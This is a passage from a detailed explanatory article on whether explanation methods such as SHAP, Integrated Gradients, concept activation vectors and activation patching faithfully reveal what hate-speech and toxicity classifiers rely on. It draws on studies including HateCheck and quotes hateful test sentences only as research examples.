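| Task and method | Network relies on the tag | Normal network |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
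| Hand X-rays, Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Hand X-rays, Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dog breeds, Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Dog breeds, Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

For the dog breeds, the columns are almost the same, and the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better when the network did not rely on the tag. A developer who saw a highlighted tag could not have told whether the classifier relied on it. A planted test that includes only networks with the shortcut would miss this problem, because a method that always highlights unusual objects would get a perfect score. Bastings and colleagues explained only networks that had learned the planted rule, so their results don't show how often each method would falsely indicate a shortcut.

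Adebayo and colleagues then considered a user who sees only images without the planted feature. They compared heatmaps of such images from networks with and without the shortcut. The two sets were fairly similar for Guided Backpropagation (0.64 to 0.75) and less similar for the other methods (0.32 to 0.42). The researchers conclude that none of the methods would alert the user. Their scores support this less directly than they suggest, since 0.4 is weak similarity on their own scale and the heatmaps evidently changed. But an auditor has one classifier and no clean copy to compare it with. Even if she had one, a different heatmap of an untagged hand wouldn't show her that a tag was the cause.

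#### Two hundred people look for the fault

The strongest evidence comes from a study in which 200 people decided whether to recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. The researchers warned only some participants about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: heatmaps, a list of the most influential training images, or scores for how strongly the output depended on named concepts. They answered on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

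For classifiers that relied on a shortcut, the median answer without any explanation was 4, so most people would have recommended them. With explanations, participants who had not been warned gave a median of 3 in all three groups. The explanations made them less confident, but 3 is the middle of the scale and hardly a rejection. Among participants who had been warned, only those shown the concept scores gave a lower median, which was 2. Those scores require someone to name the suspicious concept in advance.

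*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Adebayo and colleagues studied only images, and a reader may notice an odd word more easily than an odd patch in an X-ray.

In moderation, whether a classifier's reason is "unknown" depends partly on the auditor's experience. Auditors already suspect identity terms and can choose posts that contain them. They are less likely to anticipate an accident in how a platform collected its data. Suppose most of the hateful training posts came from one forum whose export added a stray symbol to every quotation, and the classifier learned the symbol. An auditor who reads only explanations of posts without the symbol will never see it, however faithful the explanations are. If the symbol occurs in one flagged post in 500, a random sample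 of 100 has only an 18% chance of including at least one. The auditor would then have to notice the highlighted symbol and not dismiss it as noise.

### From a planted word to a real reason

Real classifiers rarely depend on a single word that always determines the label. A hate-speech classifier may respond a little to "idiots", more to "Muslims", and even more when "let" and "here" suggest a complaint about who is allowed to do what. Many of these cues occur together, and each is sometimes wrong. A planted word is much easier to find because it is always right and has no competing cues.

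Failure on a planted word is therefore strong evidence against a method, while success is only weak evidence for it. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tester thinks a method has a 50% chance of being faithful on real posts, and that 95% of faithful methods would find a planted word, but so would 60% of unfaithful ones because the task is so easy. If the method finds the word, the chance that it is faithful rises to 61%. If it misses, the chance falls to 11%.

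A failure isn't quite conclusive, because planted words are unusual in other ways. Bastings and colleagues used tokens that they had added to the vocabulary, so the tokens were absent from BERT's general language training. A method that works with the numbers representing a token, such as Integrated Gradients, might conceivably handle these new tokens worse than ordinary words. A tester can check this by planting a rare but real word, as long as no post in the training data contradicts the rule.

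The test also examines a retrained copy of the platform's classifier, because the deployed one wasn't trained on data containing the planted word. Since the best method changed completely between the LSTM and BERT, the copy should at least have the same design, starting weights and training procedure as the deployed classifier. An outsider who can only send posts to a platform's classifier and read the scores can't run the test on it.

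In the original test, the correct explanation is known because the planted word always matches the label, which is unrealistic. A team could let the word match the label only 80% of the time, which is closer to how an identity term behaves in skewed data. But the network would then combine the word with the rest of the post, and nobody could say how high the word should rank in the explanation of a particular post.

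The team could train several classifiers on data in which the planted word agrees with the label 50, 60, 80 or 100% of the time. They could then measure how much each classifier relies on the word by adding it to harmless posts and counting how many are newly flagged, much as Adebayo and colleagues did with tags. A faithful method should give the word more weight, on average, in the classifiers that flag more of these posts. It should give the word almost no weight in the classifier trained at 50%, where the word carries no information about the label. A method that highlights the word in that classifier is responding to how unusual the word is.

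## Does the explanation predict how the classifier treats other posts?

If a classifier flagged a post because of the word "Muslims", replacing that word should lower the post's score, but changing only the insult should not. Researchers call a copy of a post with one element changed a counterfactual post. A tester can write down what an explanation predicts for the counterfactual post and then run the classifier on it.

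For "These idiots let Muslims pray here", the tester can replace "Muslims" with "nurses", replace "idiots" with a neutral word such as "neighbours", or do both. Four accounts of the original score of 0.90 predict different verdicts:

| Counterfactual post | Only "idiots" matters (X) | Only "Muslims" matters (Y) | Both words are needed | Either word is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These idiots let nurses pray here | flag | pass | pass | flag |
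| These neighbours let Muslims pray here | pass | flag | pass | flag |
| These neighbours let nurses pray here | pass | pass | pass | pass |

Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the three posts score 0.28, 0.84 and 0.05. The classifier does not flag the post about nurses but still flags the one without the insult, which supports Y. Scores of 0.88, 0.20 and 0.05 would support X. If the classifier also flagged the third post, the rest of the sentence would be enough to produce a flag, which would count against both explanations.

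People might write any of these sentences, so the test avoids the damaged inputs that make deletion tests hard to interpret. But "These people let Muslims pray here" would be a poor choice, because "these people" often introduces a complaint. Replacing "Muslims" with "Christians" would only compare one religious group with another. Any single substitute may also have its own effect on the score, so trying several professions is safer than relying on "nurses" alone.

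### A word can be necessary without being enough

Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues (2022), in *Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers*, point out that calling a word "important" can mean two things. The word may be necessary, so that changing it changes the verdict. Or it may be sufficient, so that the verdict stays the same as long as the word is there, whatever happens to the rest of the post. (A high number here means that the word is enough, whereas in deletion tests a low one does.)

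A good hate-speech classifier should treat the word "women" in "I hate women" as necessary for the hate-speech label, because "I hate oranges" isn't hate speech, but not as sufficient, because most sentences about women are harmless.

The swap to "nurses" can't show that the classifier is biased, because nurses are a profession and most definitions of hate speech cover only groups defined by characteristics such as religion, race or sex. A classifier that had learned the definition would also leave the post about nurses unflagged. To find out whether "Muslims" is a shortcut, the tester has to keep the word and make the rest of the post harmless, as in "Muslims open a bakery on Mill Street". If the classifier flags that post, it is relying too heavily on the word.

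### A ready-made set of counterfactual posts

Testers can use an existing collection of posts instead of writing every post themselves. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) built one, *HateCheck*, based on functional testing, a software engineering practice in which testers give a program chosen inputs and check its outputs without examining how it works internally. They listed 59 abilities that a classifier might need, drawing on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that work on online hate. They kept 29 and wrote a separate test for each. Eighteen tests contain hateful text, such as threats, slurs and misspelt abuse. The other 11 contain harmless text that resembles it, such as "I love immigrants", which is paired with "I hate immigrants".

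Most cases come from templates with a gap for a group's name. Röttger and colleagues filled the gaps with seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators checked each case. For 22 cases, fewer than four of the five agreed with the intended label. The researchers discarded those cases and all others from the same templates, which left 3,728.

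Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) audited five commercial moderation services in *Lost in Moderation*. They note that if a service wrongly flags more texts about one group than about another, the cause may be bias, but the labels may also be wrong or the texts about that group may be harder to judge. Changing only the group's name in a sentence avoids both problems, because the rest of the sentence can't cause a difference between the two verdicts. They combined such swaps with SHAP and concluded that the services often relied on group terms such as "black".

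Röttger and colleagues tested two BERT classifiers, trained on separate collections of tweets, and two commercial services, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table shows the percentage of cases each one classified correctly in five of the tests.

| Test and example | BERT, Davidson data | BERT, Founta data | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong dislike: "I hate immigrants" | 88.6 | 90.7 | 98.6 | 7.9 |
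| Neutral mention: "I live with two immigrants" | 20.6 | 58.7 | 84.1 | 100.0 |
| Positive mention: "I love immigrants" | 21.7 | 52.9 | 54.0 | 100.0 |
| Negated hate: "No Muslim deserves to die" | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Abuse of a profession or similar group: "Artists are parasites to our society" | 35.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 98.4 |

Suppose a developer notices that explanations of the first BERT classifier keep highlighting group names, and she suspects that the classifier flags posts because of those names. The table supports her suspicion, because the classifier flagged 78% of the positive statements about groups, which contain no abuse. She could confirm it by running "I love nurses" and "I love immigrants". If the classifier flags only the second sentence, the group name caused the flag.

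SiftNinja's perfect scores on harmless mentions are much less informative. It recognised only 7.9% of the plain statements of hatred, so it passes nearly everything and may not react to group names at all. Results on harmless posts are informative only alongside results on hateful ones.

Perspective shows that equal treatment of groups isn't enough either. Its overall accuracy was between 79.6% and 80.8% for all seven groups, yet it flagged 46% of the positive statements. A tester who only swapped one group for another would have seen almost identical results and could have missed the reaction to group names in general. (These figures date from December 2020.)

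HateCheck can also refute a pattern that an explanation suggests. The first BERT classifier was right on only 34.9% of the template sentences about women, compared with 69 to 74% for every other group. Because most HateCheck cases are hateful, it must have missed much of the hate against women. An explanation method that suggested any group name pushes this classifier towards a flag would be wrong about "women". Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, later found this gap in two of four language models on the same templates.

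Passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one because, as Röttger and colleagues note, a pass shows only that one particular weakness is absent. The test cases average fewer than nine words, have no surrounding conversation and are in English, although *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) offers similar tests in ten languages. A classifier may correctly allow "I live with two Muslims" and still flag a long news report about a mosque.

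### Which explanations predicted the errors?

Balkır and colleagues used HateCheck to see whether a score calculated on hateful sentences could predict errors on harmless ones. They trained six BERT classifiers on three collections of posts, named Founta, Davidson and Vidgen after their first authors. For each collection, they trained one classifier to detect hate and another to detect abuse in general.

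They then took openly hateful HateCheck sentences about women and Muslims that a classifier had flagged correctly. To estimate the sufficiency of the group name, they kept it, had a language model rewrite other parts of the sentence, and measured how often the flag remained. To estimate its necessity, they rewrote the group name, sometimes along with other words, and measured how often the flag disappeared. They trained the language model only on harmless texts because it might otherwise have completed a sentence about Muslims with new abuse, which the classifier would have flagged.

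If a group name has high sufficiency, the classifier should also flag neutral and positive sentences that contain it. HateCheck has 45 such sentences for each of the two groups. The table compares some of the results with SHAP's and LIME's average attributions for the same name in the hateful sentences.

| Classifier and group name | Sufficiency | SHAP | LIME | Harmless sentences flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
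| Founta, hate: "women" | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.018 | 2% |
| Founta, hate: "Muslims" | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.013 | 78% |
| Founta, abuse: "Muslims" | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.042 | 78% |
| Davidson, hate: "Muslims" | 0.74 | 0.89 | −0.002 | 78% |
| Davidson, abuse: "Muslims" | 0.41 | 0.37 | −0.032 | 22% |
| Vidgen, hate: "women" | 0.71 | 0.89 | 0.012 | 36% |

Sufficiency predicted the classifiers' errors well. By contrast, SHAP gave "Muslims" nearly the same attribution in the two abuse classifiers from Founta and Davidson (0.39 and 0.37), although one flagged 78% of the harmless sentences and the other 22%. LIME gave the word a slightly negative attribution in Davidson's hate classifier, although that classifier also flagged 78% of the harmless sentences.

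Balkır and colleagues fairly conclude that sufficiency and necessity capture biases that the other two methods miss, but SHAP did better than these examples suggest. Across all 12 combinations of classifier and group, the rank correlation with the share of harmless sentences flagged, calculated from their published figures, is 0.98 for sufficiency, 0.79 for SHAP and 0.60 for LIME. Twelve related results can't support precise comparisons, but SHAP's attributions clearly carried some information about the errors.

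Sufficiency was also more likely to predict the HateCheck results because its calculation already runs the classifier on sentences that keep the group name and replace the abuse with harmless text, which is close to the HateCheck test itself. SHAP measures the name's contribution to the classifier's output on the original hateful sentence. Its high value for "women" in Vidgen's hate classifier may be correct, because the word was nearly always necessary there (0.96), but it would be a mistake to treat that value as a prediction for harmless sentences.

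Necessity was useful for predicting the results of the "nurses" swap. Founta's abuse classifier had the lowest necessity for both group names (0.54 and 0.65). It flagged 45% of the abuse aimed at groups such as artists, as one might expect from its training labels, but it also flagged 37% of complaints about objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower". Vidgen's hate classifier had the highest necessity (0.96 and 0.97). It flagged 2% of the abuse aimed at groups such as artists and none of the complaints about objects.

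### Repairing what the explanation found

A developer can also test an explanation by trying to fix the problem it identifies. If a classifier's false positives come from its reliance on group names, training it to rely on them less should reduce those errors on posts it has never seen.

Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, tried this with BERT. They trained one set of classifiers on posts from Gab and another on sentences from Stormfront, a white-supremacist forum. To explain them, they used Sampling-and-Occlusion, which averages the effect of hiding a word over different neighbouring words that a language model supplies:

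φ(w) = average over neighbouring words of [ s(post) − s(post with w hidden) ]

Here, s is the classifier's raw score for "hate" minus its raw score for "not hate". On Gab, the 20 words with the highest averages included "jews", "islam", "muslim" and "mexican" as well as slurs.

Kennedy and colleagues then added a penalty to the training:

total loss = classification error + α × sum of φ(w)² over the group names in the post

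The penalty pushes the explained importance of 25 listed names towards zero, and α sets its strength. To measure the effect, the researchers collected 12,500 New York Times articles containing those names and assumed that none was hateful, apart from quotations, so any flag counts as a false positive. One flagged text described ethnic hatred between black Africans. Because it mentioned hatred and threats as well as the word "black", that text alone wouldn't show what caused the flag.

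Purohit, Iqbal and Mullick (2021), in *Reproducibility Report*, repeated most of the experiments with much of the original code. The table gives the original and repeated results for classifiers trained on Gab. Each result is an average, and the original results are averages over ten runs.

| Training method | News articles flagged, original | F1 on Gab, original | News articles flagged, repeat | F1 on Gab, repeat |
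|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 22.2% | 67.9 | 29.5% | 60.1 |
| Group names deleted from all texts | 10.2% | 63.4 | 15.7% | 57.8 |
| Penalty using simple occlusion | 10.6% | 64.1 | 9.8% | 56.5 |
| Penalty using Sampling-and-Occlusion, α = 0.1 | 16.8% | 69.5 | 25.4% | 64.2 |
| Penalty using Sampling-and-Occlusion, α = 1 | 9.9% | 66.7 | – | – |

In the original study, the stronger penalty reduced the false positives by more than half and barely affected F1 on Gab. The weaker penalty helped less. When Purohit and colleagues repeated the study, the weaker penalty lowered the share of flagged articles by only four percentage points, which could be chance given how much the runs varied. They report no Gab result for the stronger penalty, so their repeat neither confirms nor refutes the original study's most impressive figure.

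Purohit and colleagues did test the stronger penalty on Stormfront. In the original study, the share of articles flagged fell from 7.7% to 4.6% with the penalty, but in the repeat it rose slightly, from 8.1% to 9.1%. Their figures seem more reliable than their summary of what they reproduced. They count the Stormfront improvements among the reproduced claims, despite the rise. They also say they couldn't reproduce the claim that, on Gab, the penalty's main advantage over deleting names was higher recall, but they report recall of 66.2% with the penalty and 56.0% with the names deleted.

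#### What else could explain the improvement?

With the stronger penalty, recall on Gab rose slightly, from 66.8% to 69.4%, so the classifier didn't make fewer mistakes on news articles simply by flagging less of everything.

Deleting the names altogether, which requires no explanation method, reduced the false positives about as much as the stronger penalty did. This is good evidence that the names caused many of the errors, and it makes the diagnosis more credible. It is much weaker evidence that Sampling-and-Occlusion was responsible for a correct diagnosis, because Kennedy and colleagues had chosen the 25 names from the largest weights in a simple word-count classifier, and many people already suspected such words. Their method did preserve more of the ability to detect hate, with an F1 of 66.7 against 63.4 for deletion, which makes it a better repair but doesn't show that the explanation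 is more faithful.

After the repair, the explanations ranked "Muslim" 1,855 places lower among important words, while "infection" and "poisoned" moved into the top 20. Kennedy and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier had learned to use the context. But "alive", "stayed" and "ought" also moved into the top 20, and they have little to do with hate. Either the classifier had picked up new accidental cues or the rankings were noisy. A useful control would be to penalise 25 equally common words that don't name groups. If false positives on news fell as much, the group names could not be the whole explanation.

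### What SHAP and Integrated Gradients cannot guarantee

SHAP's scores predicted some of the errors in Balkır's classifiers and missed others. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that users can't rely on such predictions without further knowledge of the classifier. Their result covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients are. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's scores for the input and the baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate functions of each feature, every feature gets the attribution that its own function would receive alone.

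In an invented example, three classifiers classify posts using only the number of exclamation marks. The post to be explained has four, and the baseline has none.

| Exclamation marks | Classifier A | Classifier B | Classifier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (baseline) | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 4 (the post) | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Because there is only one feature, completeness means the attribution must be 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60 for all three classifiers. If the user removes one exclamation mark, A's score falls, B's rises and C's stays the same. The attribution correctly describes the difference from a post with no exclamation marks, but the user can't tell from it which of the three classifiers she has.

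Bilodeau and colleagues show that this can happen with any two kinds of behaviour near the input. Suppose a user looks at an attribution and decides whether the score would rise or fall if a feature increased. Let specificity be her worst-case chance of recognising a rising model, and sensitivity her worst-case chance of recognising a falling one. For any complete and linear method:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

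Someone who ignores the attribution and tosses a coin gets 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attributions can guarantee better. The proof constructs one model of each kind with the same attribution, so a user who sees only the attribution must give the same answer for both models.

The theorem needs two main assumptions. First, the feature must have a range of nearby values, and the baseline must include some values outside that range. Second, the set of possible models must be varied enough to include ones that behave in either way near the input and follow different straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can do this, but purely linear models can't, and for those the attributions do reveal how the output responds.

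How far the theorem applies to posts depends on how the post is changed. The proof uses continuous features, although Bilodeau and colleagues say that it extends to discrete features with more than a few values. If a word can only be kept or deleted, the feature has just two values, and deletion is often the baseline itself. Replacing "Muslims" with one of thousands of other words is closer to what the theorem covers. SHAP, for example, may compare "Muslims" with a missing word, and that comparison may not show how the classifier would treat the post if the word were "nurses" or "Christians".

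The result is also about the worst case, so SHAP may still be useful on some classifiers. SHAP's correlation of 0.79 with the HateCheck errors is compatible with the result, because six BERT networks trained in similar ways are not the worst case. But a user can't know whether SHAP is useful on her own classifier without evidence about that classifier.

Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments in which they trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of ordinary measurements and three of images, and changed individual features by up to 10% of their range. In almost all the experiments, SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance, both at predicting whether increasing a feature would raise the output and at finding features to which the output was sensitive. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the measurements, but every method was near chance on the images.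 None of the datasets contained text, so it is still unclear how large the problem is for moderation.

Their practical advice is to run the changed inputs. If the output can change only at a limited rate L, testing n randomly chosen values within a distance δ detects a change of at least ε with this probability:

sensitivity = 1 − (1 − 2ε / (Lδ))^n

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the test detects the change for a single feature 92% of the time using five runs, with no false alarms. The number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of features, so testing ten features together takes roughly 20,000 runs for a sensitivity above 90%.

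A moderator who wants to know how the classifier would treat a post if "nurses" replaced "Muslims" can run it once on the edited post and get an exact answer for that post. This is simpler and more reliable than inferring the result from a heatmap of attributions. Attributions can still help her decide which words to change, because a 20-word post has too many possible rewrites to try them all.

### The same behaviour can come from different calculations

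Even if the classifier behaves exactly as Y predicts on every counterfactual post, its network may not contain a calculation corresponding to "the post names Muslims". One classifier might react only to the word "Muslims", and another to any vocabulary connected with Islam. Both could give the same verdicts on every template sentence about Muslims, but only the second would flag "The mosque on Mill Street opens at nine". A developer who concluded from the template tests that the word itself was the problem might remove it from the training data and leave much of the bias in place.

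Testing more posts can distinguish these two classifiers, but it can't distinguish two networks that return the same score for every possible input and calculate it in different ways. Sundararajan and colleagues require an attribution method to give identical results for such networks, a condition called implementation invariance. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* also discusses this condition. Integrated Gradients satisfies it, so it cannot show which calculation a network uses. That matters to a developer who plans to alter part of the network, but not to a user who only wants to know which edit would get her post through.

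Good results on a test set establish much less than identical scores on every input would. *Signal or noise?* describes networks for classifying heart recordings that differed only in the random numbers used to start their training. All performed well, but their attribution maps correlated only moderately, at 0.52 on average. The study suggests that the networks had found different, equally valid internal representations, though noise in the attribution methods may also have contributed. A researcher can't distinguish these possibilities from the networks' verdicts alone and would have to measure what happens inside the networks.

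## Can measurements inside the network confirm an explanation?

Networks that work differently can classify posts the same way, so a developer with full access to a classifier has reason to look inside it. She can record the numbers each layer produces for a post, calculate how the score would change if those numbers shifted slightly, and overwrite some of them while the network runs.

RoBERTa-base computes 768 numbers per token in each layer, and none of them is labelled "names a religion" or "is an insult". So the developer first has to find out whether, and where, the network encodes the information that an explanation refers to.

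### Finding the direction of a concept

One way to test an explanation inside the network is to look for a direction in a layer that corresponds to a human idea. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced such directions, called "concept activation vectors", for image classifiers.

To test whether the classifier reacts to mentions of Muslims, a tester could collect 100 short texts that mention them and 100 random texts. She runs all 200 through the classifier and saves the list of numbers that one layer produces for each text. She then trains a simple linear classifier to separate the two groups of lists. The concept vector v is the direction perpendicular to the linear classifier's boundary, pointing towards the texts that mention Muslims. A simpler way to get v is to average the lists for those texts.

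Next, she measures how the score responds along that direction. For an ordinary post x, let r be its list of numbers and h the part of the network that turns r into a raw score for hate:

S(x) = ∇h(r) · v

concept score = posts with S(x) > 0 / all posts tested

The gradient ∇h(r) gives the rate at which the score changes with each number in r. Suppose a layer had only two numbers per post. If v is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient is (0.5, −0.2), S is 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a small step towards the concept would raise the score. If S is positive for 90 of 100 posts, the concept score is 0.90.

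This procedure returns a vector for any set of texts, even a meaningless one. The standard control is to repeat it with many different samples and compare the results with those for random texts.

### What abuse classifiers respond to

In *Improving Generalizability in Implicitly Abusive Language Detection with Concept Activation Vectors* (2022), Nejadgholi, Fraser and Kiritchenko asked why abuse classifiers trained before the COVID-19 pandemic struggled with the anti-Asian abuse that came with it. They distinguished explicit abuse, which contains insults or profanity, from implicit abuse, such as calling the virus a Chinese attack. They defined each concept with 100 tweets, made 1,000 vectors by averaging five tweets at a time, and measured the response on 2,000 random tweets.

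The table compares concept scores with AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random abusive tweet above a random harmless one. Explicit abuse made up 85% of the abuse in one test collection and about 8% in the other.

| Classifier trained on | Concept score, explicit abuse | Concept score, implicit abuse | AUC, mostly explicit | AUC, mostly implicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
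| General tweets | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| Pandemic tweets about East Asia | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 |

The concept scores correctly indicate which classifiers have trouble with implicit abuse, but they exaggerate the contrast. For the classifier trained on general tweets, the concept score falls from 0.92 to 0.00, while AUC falls only from 0.73 to 0.69. The concept score counts only the sign of each response, so a tiny response counts as much as a large one.

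A zero for implicit abuse suggests that the classifier treats it like ordinary text, not that the direction has no effect. A direction unrelated to abuse should produce positive responses about half the time. Vectors made from random tweets also scored 0.00, probably because an average of ordinary tweets points towards harmless text.

Nejadgholi and colleagues then used the vectors to choose new training data for the Wikipedia classifier. Adding the 3,000 tweets that their method rated least explicit raised F1 on the mostly implicit collection from 0.27 to 0.61. Adding the 4,000 tweets on which the classifier was least confident raised it to 0.54, and adding all 16,000 raised it to 0.58. They used the test data to choose how many tweets to add for each method, so the figures are somewhat optimistic, but the diagnosis did lead to a more effective choice of training data.

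#### Sentiment and group names

The same approach can test explanation Y's general claim that a group's name raises the score. In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) examined a RoBERTa classifier from the Detoxify family whose developers had trained it to treat groups more equally. The researchers filled the template "They are ..." with 100 adjectives at each of five sentiment levels. For the toxicity label, the concept score was 0.87 for very negative adjectives, 0.47 for negative ones and 0 for the other three levels. As expected, random tweets scored 0 and profanities scored 0.88.

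When a group's name replaced "They", neutral adjectives now had high scores for every group tested except women and disabled people. For Muslims, gay people and Black people, the scores stayed high even with very positive adjectives. For disabled people, the classifier did not respond even to very negative ones. "These things are ..." produced no response at any level, so the sentence structure wasn't the cause.

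Nejadgholi and colleagues checked the "They are ..." scores against the classifier's behaviour by adding the sentences to random tweets. As expected, very negative sentences raised the probability of toxicity most, by 0.22 on average, followed by negative ones at 0.12 and neutral ones at 0.01. But a mixture of very negative and very positive sentences raised it by 0.11 and had a concept score of only 0.01. The researchers take this as evidence that the score picks out coherent concepts. It also shows that a set of sentences can have a low concept score even when half of them raise the probability a great deal.

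### Is negative emotion enough for a flag?

People who describe discrimination often use negative words about their own group's treatment, so a classifier that labels text abusive whenever it contains such words will silence some of the people it should protect. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested three public RoBERTa classifiers for this error, which they call false sufficiency.

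They began with two HateCheck tests of 140 sentences each. One contains hateful sentences such as "Muslims are disgusting", and the other contains objections such as "You have to stop calling Muslims disgusting". They measured accuracy at every possible threshold and subtracted the area under the resulting curve from 1. Because the two sets are equally large, this reduces to

false sufficiency = [1 − (mean score of hateful sentences − mean score of harmless ones)] / 2

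A perfect classifier gets 0, and one that cannot separate the sets gets 0.5. A classifier that passed everything would also get 0.5, so interpreting the measure requires looking at the scores themselves. Here, all three classifiers flagged most sentences of both kinds over a wide range of thresholds.

The researchers then made concept vectors from sentences that combine a group's name with a word for disgust or anger. Besides the concept score, they calculated a magnitude, the sum of the positive responses divided by the number of tweets. In the table, the values in brackets are for random concepts.

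| Classifier | False sufficiency | Concept score | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | 0.41 | 0.67 (0.5) | 0.05 (0.00) |
| Jigsaw | 0.40 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.04 (0.05) |
| TweetEval | 0.50 | 1.00 (0.7) | 0.15 (0.01) |

By the formula, Jigsaw's classifier scored the hateful sentences 0.20 higher on average than the objections, while TweetEval's scored both the same on average. The magnitude correctly identifies TweetEval's classifier as the worst, but the concept score doesn't, because Jigsaw's classifier also reached 1.00.

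A second test used groups such as doctors and teachers and treated disgust, anger, sadness and fear separately. The TweetEval classifier again had the largest magnitudes. The two approaches disagree about the other two classifiers, although Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that the approaches agree. For all four emotions, the Jigsaw classifier had a larger magnitude than the Civil Comments classifier but a lower false sufficiency. For disgust, the Jigsaw classifier had a magnitude of 0.08 and a false sufficiency of 0.08, compared with 0.05 and 0.13 for the Civil Comments classifier. For anger, the TweetEval and Civil Comments classifiers had almost the same false sufficiency (0.36 and 0.35), but their magnitudes were 0.17 and 0.02.

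The method found the worst of three classifiers, but a random guess would do that one time in three. The researchers advise against using the values as absolute scores or treating a good result as proof that a classifier is sound. The vectors are another weak point. In the pandemic study, vectors from linear classifiers depended so much on the choice of random texts that the results weren't reproducible, so the team averaged instead. The 2023 study used linear classifiers again, and the concept scores for its random concepts varied widely, with standard deviations of 0.4.

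### Present in the network, or used by it?

A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's internal numbers. If a probe can predict from layer 8, with 97% accuracy, whether a post names a religion, then that information is present in layer 8. But RoBERTa learned a great deal about language before it was trained to detect hate, and the later layers may not use most of it. The probe would succeed whether or not the hate score depended on religion.

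In *LLM Safety From Within*, Jiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) exploit this gap by building a detector from probes on the inner layers of a language model. It outperforms open guard models, which are language models that judge whether content breaks a safety policy. They say these guard models read only the last layer and miss useful information in the earlier ones. Their probes show what information a detector could use, but not what an existing guard model does use.

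Unlike a probe, a concept vector measures how the score would respond to a small hypothetical change in the network's activations along that vector. But the post in question may not have moved the activations in that direction. To show that the network used some information on a particular post, the tester has to change that information and see whether the score changes, which researchers call an intervention.

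### Replacing one word's representation

Activation patching copies a network's internal numbers, called activations, from one run into another. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) describes the usual procedure, which compares two contrasting inputs and replaces one activation at a time.

In the running example, the tester runs "These idiots let Muslims pray here" (0.90) and "These idiots let nurses pray here" (0.28), and saves every layer's numbers for both. Then she runs the first post again. When the network reaches layer 2, she overwrites the numbers at the position of "Muslims" with those saved for "nurses", lets the remaining layers run as usual and reads the score. She repeats this for other layers. (The nouns must take up the same number of tokens, or the positions won't match.)

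patching effect = (0.90 − score after patching) / (0.90 − 0.28)

With invented scores, the results might be:

| Where she replaces the numbers for "Muslims" | Score | Patching effect |
|---|---|---|
| Input, before the first layer | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Layer 2 | 0.32 | 0.94 |
| Layer 6 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Layer 10 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

Replacing the numbers at the input is the same as typing "nurses", so the first row adds nothing to the test with counterfactual posts. The other rows show where the information travels. By layer 10 the noun's position hardly matters, because earlier layers have already passed the information to other positions. A tester who patched only layer 10 would wrongly conclude that the classifier did not use the word.

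The drop at layer 2 supports explanation Y, but it needs controls. The tester can insert the numbers for "Muslims" from another post, such as "These idiots let Muslims park here". If the score falls then too, the copying itself is disturbing the network. She can also shift the original numbers in random directions, by the same distance as inserting the numbers for "nurses" moved them. If the score falls as much, the position is sensitive to any change of that size. She can also patch in reverse, putting the numbers for "Muslims" into the post about nurses, to see whether the representation is enough to raise the score.

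Even a clear result doesn't show which property of the noun matters, because the copied list contains everything the network has stored there, perhaps including that the noun is capitalised or names a religion. The tester could replace only the part along a concept vector, but *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025) notes that patching part of a representation can lead to misleading interpretations. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) adds that results depend on the inputs, the patch size and the measure of behaviour. It treats patching as evidence that the patched part contributes to the behaviour in one set-up, not as a complete account of the model.

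### Switching off parts of a toxicity classifier

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, applied a cruder intervention to real classifiers. They replaced the output of one attention head at a time with zeros and measured the effect on 10,000 texts, half of them toxic. (They call this activation patching, although they copy nothing from another run.)

| Classifier and training data | Accuracy | Drop without the most important head |
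|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw comments | 78.4% | 5.0 points |
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw comments | 79.9% | 11.6 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 82.4% | 0.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 86.0% | 0.5 points |

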